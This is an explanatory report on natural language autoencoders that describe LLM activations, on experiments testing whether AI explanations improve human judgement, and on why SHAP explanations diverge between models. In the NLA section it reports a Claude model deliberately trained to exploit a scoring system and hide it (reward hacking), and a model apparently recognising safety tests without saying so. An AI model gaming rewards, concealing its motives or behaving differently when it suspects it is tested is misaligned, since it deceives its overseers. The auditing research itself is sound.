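A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words, without needing a fixed list of labels or a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original activation from the description alone.

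If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training reduces the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than outputting that average every time, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

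Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the original activation is (0.6, 0.8), its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6) and the average activation is (0.2, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for the reconstruction and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for the average. If these errors were typical, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.20 = 0.60.

The two copies need a preliminary training stage, because a language model has never been given an activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize snippets of text by listing the four or five things a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage typically brought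 the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

In the main stage, the verbalizer writes new descriptions and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from them. Training reinforces the descriptions that lead to the smallest errors and also improves the reconstructor. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its initial style. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

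### Why a false description can score well

The loss compares two lists of numbers, so it doesn't require the text between them to be readable or true. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The verbalizer could also copy the passage the model was reading, and it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

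To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, reordered their points and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly each time, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

A readable description can still be false. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description of the lender's model reads, "This activation responds to words about debt, and the model is deciding that the applicant is unreliable." The first half of that sentence may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a different false claim, would hardly change the score.

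In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this by corrupting the initial summaries. They trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B normally. For another, they told Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but completely false. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although only 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims and 0.7 per cent of the second's were true of the text.

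False text may work so well because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67, so a description can get most of its score from one correct detail.

Training does remove useless material. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary. The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 12 per cent of the main training stage, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

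### Changing a rhyme and tracing a Russian reply

The loss cannot show that a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

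To test whether this activation influenced the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation at the line break. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, "rabbit" disappeared, but the intervention worked only about half the time. Some of the new lines made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

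The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, odd numbers became much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but argue that it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

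NLAs also helped explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

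It is less clear how much the NLA contributed to the diagnosis. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined this and three other published case studies, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 per cent on one test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are more useful for checking whether an NLA is improving than whether it is needed.

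An auditing exercise gives stronger evidence of usefulness. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in an automated scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA. Without one, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when it had other tools for examining activations. Either way, the auditor had no access to the training data that had produced the motive.

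Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test in 16 per cent of cases, although it never mentioned this. The figure for real conversations was below 1 per cent. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that a more realistic prompt changes many things at once, so the NLA may be detecting artificial wording rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

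### Right theme, wrong details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, or invented details presented as fact. In one example, a model read a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The description had the subject right but wrongly claimed that the passage named a particular source. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner report that 64 per cent of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details.

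Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. If the descriptions at ten neighbouring tokens in a loan application all mention debt, debt is probably part of what the model is representing. If only one of them mentions an unpaid car loan, an auditor should check the application.

The reconstructor is a weaker check. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether a single claim was true.

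These results cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. A claim that the model is looking for an excuse to refuse the applicant can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and testing any conclusion with another method.

Outside researchers have found even higher rates of confabulation on open-weight models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released. A language model answered questions about the source text and chose the text's real continuation from ten options. For both tasks, it saw only the description. It also checked each claim in the description against the source. All figures are percentages.

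| Model under study | Questions about the source answered correctly | Continuation chosen correctly | Claims that the source contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

The descriptions therefore contained much useful information, even though the text did not support most of their claims. The last column may overstate the problem, because a claim counted as unsupported could still be true of the model's processing.

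Findings differ on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main stage of training. The difference may come from the models, the training or how each team judged the claims. Outsiders cannot repeat the Claude experiment to find out, because they do not have Claude's activations.

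Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose a description narrows an activation down to two opposite possibilities. The best single guess is halfway between them, which may be no better than a guess made without the description, in which case the verbalizer is not rewarded for providing useful information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to represent the whole range of activations that fit a description. It reduced the share of unsupported claims from 77.8 to 60.8 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and by about 9 to 12 percentage points for two other models, but most claims were still unsupported.

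Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training reduced errors by making the verbalizer vaguer. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA's explanation included made-up links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the new NLA's explanation described an academic event at a "likely university setting". Applying the rewards only in a short final stage of training made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness.

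### Finding the cause of a decision

Even an accurate description of an activation may not explain a decision. A refused applicant wants to know whether the manager's note caused the refusal, which depends on what the model would have done without the note.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs help with such questions. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because of the names "max" and "min" in it. When the researchers changed these to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

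Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. It always had the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the loan example, a description might mention the manager's note and then a likely refusal, leaving an auditor to guess whether the two were connected.

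Two other studies support the same conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could detect when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and changes to the NLA's design did not raise them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood found that an NLA's explanation can mention an influence without indicating whether it changed the outcome. One possible reason is that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

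These results are compatible with the successful auditing exercise. The motive in that exercise came from special training rather than the prompt, so it stood out in the descriptions. In an ordinary decision, the cause is usually something in the prompt, which an auditor can already read. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Editing the prompt and rerunning the model is a more direct test when an auditor can do it. For a lender, this would mean removing the note and resubmitting the application.

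Current NLAs also have difficulty describing calculations. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) gave open-weight models about 900 competition mathematics problems to answer without written steps. On the 123 easiest problems, the descriptions before correct answers resembled a coherent chain of reasoning in only 16 per cent of cases for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

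Some of that reasoning may have been guesswork. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, without seeing any activations. The activations could be reconstructed as well from the best of ten imitations as from the real description. Hu and Greenblatt also varied one number in a problem, the price of a can of soup. For all three NLAs they tested, the average activation across the versions had a smaller error than the NLA's reconstruction. An NLA of this quality might not reliably distinguish an income of €22,000 from one of €24,000, even if the lender's model treats the two very differently.

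### Who can use the method

An NLA requires access to the model's activations, which the developers of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini do not give to customers. It also requires a verbalizer and a reconstructor trained for that model. Anthropic can therefore run the method on Claude, and has done so in its audits before release, but a lender that uses Claude through the API cannot. A regulator or outside auditor would need Anthropic to give them access or run the test for them.

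Open-weight models are easier to study. Anthropic released its training code and trained NLAs for several Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for examining language models, lets visitors try them without training anything. Other people have also used the code, including an independent developer, ceselder, whose *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports an FVE of about 78 per cent for a newer Qwen model.

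Training an NLA is expensive but feasible for a well-funded auditor. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An NLA also seems to work on closely related versions of the same model, so a lender that had adapted an open-weight model might not need to train a new NLA.

One experiment suggests that unrelated models could share a verbalizer. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* describes a mathematical map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's, which allowed Gemma's verbalizer to describe 45 of Qwen's internal patterns. These descriptions were much closer to those from Qwen's own verbalizer than to descriptions of random patterns. Fitting such a map requires activations from both models, so outsiders could not use this method on a closed model.

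Running an NLA also takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 2,000-token loan file in full would produce around a million tokens. That is too long to send to an applicant, so another language model would have to condense it, which could introduce errors. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. Averaging over moderate stretches made it easier to detect when a model was inventing information, but it also hid a secret word that was most visible at a single position. It could hide a short note from the manager in a loan file in the same way.

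## Do plain-language explanations help people judge AI results?

Suppose a loan officer reviews the model's recommendations before the lender acts on them. The officer should accept the sound ones and overrule the mistaken ones, so an explanation is useful only if it helps the officer tell them apart. Researchers test this by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI results, accompanied by different kinds of explanation.

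### Liking, understanding, trust and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether readers like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the model's reasons, whether they trust the result more and accept it more often, and whether they get better at accepting right results and rejecting wrong ones. For example, readers of XAIstories liked the stories and understood credit decisions better with them, but nobody measured whether they could spot a bad decision.

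The invented counts below show how trust can rise while accuracy stays the same. The officer reviews 100 recommendations, 50 right and 50 wrong.

| Explanation (invented figures) | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Informative | 40 | 15 | 55 | 75 |

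With the persuasive explanations, the officer accepts 20 more recommendations, but 10 of those are wrong, which cancels out the gain from the 10 correct ones. These explanations would still score higher than the informative ones in a survey that measured only trust.

A small experiment in Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, produced a similar pattern. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0 per cent right on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, which was either prose or a heatmap. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed after they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

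### Answers that readers cannot check

People who can solve a problem themselves don't need an explanation to judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati therefore gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026). Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

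The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, arguments for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. All figures are percentages.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
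| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.1 | n/a |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 64.0 |
| Arguments for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for traces. People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw one-sided arguments. Those who saw traces accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw no explanation, and accepted many more right answers.

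The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3 per cent when people saw the answer alone and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent for the four kinds of explanation. By this measure, every kind of explanation helped a little, but the groups were small enough that most of the differences could be due to chance.

The last column shows whether participants felt that each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. These impressions can match the facts poorly. One-sided arguments scored highest, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written them afterwards. The trace scored lowest, although it was the only text that DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged only 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 35.6 per cent accepted and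 66.7 per cent judged correctly when they did not.

### Arguments for and against an answer

For the two-sided explanations, DeepSeek-V3 was given the problem and the answer, and wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. In one example, the answer to a calculus problem was correct. DeepSeek-V3 supported it by working through the solution. For the case against, it listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, but didn't find any in the answer.

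People who saw both sides accepted 57.3 per cent of the AI's answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

The evidence for this advantage is limited. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems, people judged answers more accurately with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but the difference was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of percentages. People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations, but this difference was statistically significant only in comparison with one-sided arguments. Reasoning summaries also improved both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones, by smaller amounts, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided format as the only one that helped with both. Two-sided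 explanations could be twice as long as one-sided ones, so some of their benefit may come from the extra information.

One possible reason for a real benefit is that explanations of wrong answers may include more evidence against those answers. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared language models' explanations with the evidence that simpler, transparent models used for the same texts. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more of the evidence that pointed to a different answer than explanations of correct ones did. A reader who sees the evidence for and against an answer might notice that the evidence against it is unusually strong.

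Two-sided explanations did not help everyone. Among participants who said they might solve a problem with more time, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with both sides and 47.4 per cent with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 61.5 per cent with both sides and 80.0 per cent with the answer alone. Arguments against a correct answer may have made people doubt what they knew, though this group probably made few of the judgements.

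The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, which made scepticism valuable. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, people shown traces would have judged about 74 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 67 per cent for people shown both sides. A lender with a very accurate model might therefore lose more from officers who reject good recommendations than from officers who accept bad ones.

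A two-sided explanation of this kind does not describe how the model reached its answer, so a lender could not use it to tell an applicant why the model refused the loan. A narrator could come closer to explaining the refusal, because a SHAP table usually contains factors on both sides. The German applicant's letter, for example, listed a good credit history in the applicant's favor and the length of the loan against. Palod and colleagues did not test explanations based on attributions.

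### Finding a faulty step

A loan officer might also need to find the mistake in a model's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects people's ability to do this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026). They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. Each solution came in six formats, and the final answer was always correct.

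The researchers then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants had to say which step was wrong, if any. A false alarm means reporting an error in a solution that had none.

| Format | Share who preferred it overall | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
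| Steps chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Sixteen people said it made them most confident in a decision, and only four said this of plain steps, which did best on both tests. But many readers said that a series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, and they did locate 90.5 per cent of the errors in that format.

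The differences in false alarms are less certain because the counts are small. Each participant judged each format on only one problem. The highest rate is consistent with 5 false alarms in 24 judgements, and the lowest with 2 in 26.

Extra structure also had mixed effects on understanding. With the template, 64 per cent of responses identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, more than with any other format. But participants using the template agreed least about which step mattered most, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lim and colleagues did not test whether people would reject a wrong final answer, because the study included no wrong final answers.

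### Predictions and logic questions

Explanations seem to help more with some tasks than with others. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw GPT-4o's explanation of its prediction. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation, and a follow-up analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) also found no significant change in accuracy when people predicting incomes or reoffending saw a language model's analysis.

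The result was very different for logic questions from the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5 per cent, and those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5 per cent. With the explanations, people were more likely both to follow right answers (89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent) and to correct wrong ones (47.5 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent). People who saw explanations by human experts instead scored lower, at 55.5 per cent.

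The difference probably arises because a reader can check a logical argument against the question. An explanation of an income prediction might be that married graduates tend to earn more, which may be true but doesn't show whether this particular graduate does. Loan decisions are more like income predictions, because nothing in the application settles whether the applicant will repay.

### Radiologists and caseworkers

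The most favourable result with professionals comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI help. The second received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third received its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

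Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Showing a list of five diagnoses had no clear benefit.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their suggestion that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the brief output. With the list, they followed a wrong first choice 80.0 per cent of the time.

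Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a brief answer. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this also left fewer cases to compare. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of doctors.

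Professionals can also struggle to judge AI advice in their own field. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles on the rules for food assistance. Without a chatbot, they answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. With chatbot suggestions that were at least 96 per cent accurate, they scored 27 percentage points higher. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy from 75 to about 30 per cent.

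The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also ignored some good advice, answering only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right. The experiment shows a problem that explanations would have to solve, but not whether they can, because it did not compare suggestions with and without explanations.

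### Does fluent prose hide errors?

Clumsy writing can warn a reader that the author did not understand the subject. Language models remove this warning because their output is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people often judge an explanation by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise, without studying it closely. Developers train models on human preferences, which favour long and detailed answers, so training may make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

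In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This fits the argument that fluent language makes people rely on AI too much, but the experiment compared having an explanation with having none, so the effect could come from the content rather than the fluency. A direct test would give the same reasons in good and bad prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no studies that directly tested whether fluency causes overreliance.

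Other evidence suggests that fluency is at most part of the problem. Marusich and colleagues varied explanation style, and the most persuasive versions did not increase reliance more than the neutral ones. People also follow bad advice that contains no argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested category was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

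### Uncertainty, evidence and counterfactuals

Designers might counter these problems by showing readers something besides prose, most simply how certain the model is. Cohen and colleagues tested this by showing people the probability the model gave to each possible answer. On visual puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2 per cent for people shown prose explanations, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, probabilities did not improve accuracy.

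Stated confidence can also mislead. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that laypeople doing a loan-application task relied more on the AI when it reported high confidence. Relying on it more helps only if confident answers are more often right. In the study that tested self-explanations by predicting models' next answers, confident answers were right less often.

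Evidence that readers can check has helped more, with one serious exception. Kim and colleagues found that people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when the answers came with links to sources. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the explanations in the experiment did.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI system's answers with passages from medical texts and let them change their answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

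The exception was wrong answers that seemed to have support. When a physician had the right answer and the system had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed convincing, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer without doing so, which may make an error harder to notice.

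A loan officer could test a counterfactual explanation. If it states that the model would have approved a 24-month loan, the officer can change the term and run the model again. This would reveal a false explanation but not necessarily a bad decision, because a model can consistently follow a bad rule. None of these experiments included counterfactual explanations, so we can't tell from them whether such explanations help people reject wrong results. A lender that used them would also need software to check each one before the officer saw it, because language models often get their own counterfactuals wrong.

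## Why do explanations of the same result differ between developers?

### Two models with matching scores

Two developers can build models that give every applicant on record the same score, but faithful explanations of those scores can still differ. Suppose developers A and B have the same records of income and savings, both measured as distances from the average in units of €10,000. In these records the two distances are always equal, so someone who earns €10,000 more than average also has €10,000 more than average in savings. Developer A's model scores an applicant as 2 × income, and developer B's as 2 × savings, so their scores match for everyone in the data.

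An applicant earns €22,000, where the average is €37,000, and has €5,000 in savings, where the average is €20,000. That puts the applicant at −1.5 on both measures. Each model gives a score of −3, and both lenders refuse the loan. SHAP values divide the −3 between the two inputs, but the division depends on how the software fills in an input it treats as missing. Interventional SHAP values vary each input separately, while observational SHAP values account for the correlation between the inputs.

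| SHAP values for (income, savings) | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Observational | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The interventional calculation replaces a missing input with its average, regardless of the other input. A's score therefore drops from 0 to −3 when the model receives the applicant's income, and savings make no difference. The observational calculation estimates the missing input from the other one. The savings alone imply an income of −1.5, so A's expected score is already −3 before the model receives the income. Whichever input comes first is credited with the whole −3, and averaging over both orders gives each input −1.5.

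The interventional values produce different letters, both faithful. If the applicant saved another €15,000 on the same income, A's score would stay at −3 and B's would rise to 0. The observational values produce identical letters, but each attributes part of the score to an input that the model ignores. An applicant who responded to A's letter by saving more would get the same result.

Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated. If income and savings had the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the observational values would be (−1.8, −1.2) for A and (−1.2, −1.8) for B, so the two letters would again give different main reasons.

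Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational values should depend on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index had interventional values of zero because it was not an input, but its observational values were nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs. Observational values can therefore help someone who suspects that a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developer left out, such as sex.

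Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for refused borrowers. They moved the features of LendingClub loan applicants to the average one at a time, starting with the explanation's highest-ranked feature. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the observational one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, and moving the feature to its average removes exactly that amount from the model's output. Observational values did better for learning about the world instead of one model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a cancer drug, they recovered more of those 40 genes.

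Interventional values have a weakness too, because they can require the model's output for combinations of inputs far outside the training data, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates. To explain the refusals above, the software has to run both models on a low earner with average savings, although the records contain no such person.

The letters from A and B differ because the two models score those imaginary applicants differently. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, so if A and B gave the same score for every possible combination of income and savings, the same exact calculation would give them the same SHAP values. But the models would score a low earner with average savings differently, and that difference would affect any real applicant with that profile.

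### Different models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models trained on real data agree on an answer but not on the reasons. It trained five kinds of model on each of 24 datasets. Four combine decision trees, and the fifth, logistic regression, adds up one weighted term per feature. The study kept the cases on which all five models gave the same answer (68.3 per cent on average) and compared how each pair of models ranked the features by SHAP value.

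Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent had a rank correlation below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A letter would probably name the top three features. In a check of 20 datasets, 76.8 per cent of pairs differed on at least one of these features, and 8.0 per cent had none in common.

A further experiment added neural networks:

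| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana attributes most of the pattern to what each kind of model can represent. If experience raises pay only for people with a degree, a tree model can learn the combination, but a logistic regression has to give education and experience separate weights. Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not close this gap. But two neural networks disagreed with each other almost as often as a linear model and a tree model did, so lenders that use the same kind of model can't assume their reasons will match.

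These differences can matter in individual cases. For defendants whom both models rated as likely to reoffend, XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree program, gave most weight to previous convictions, while logistic regression gave most to age. In census data on incomes, the top three features were education, sex and age for logistic regression, and marital status, family relationship and occupation for XGBoost. Someone checking the top three reasons for sex discrimination would question the logistic regression but not XGBoost, even though both models gave the same answers for the 200 people compared.

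These figures probably overstate how often explanations of the same result differ between models. The study counts two predictions as the same if they fall on the same side of the cut-off, so one lender's model could put the risk of default at 51 per cent and another's at 95. Predictions that far apart would probably have different explanations. The main comparison also used one SHAP algorithm for tree models and another for logistic regression, which may account for part of the difference between their explanations. When the study used LIME instead of SHAP on five datasets, the gap in average correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study.

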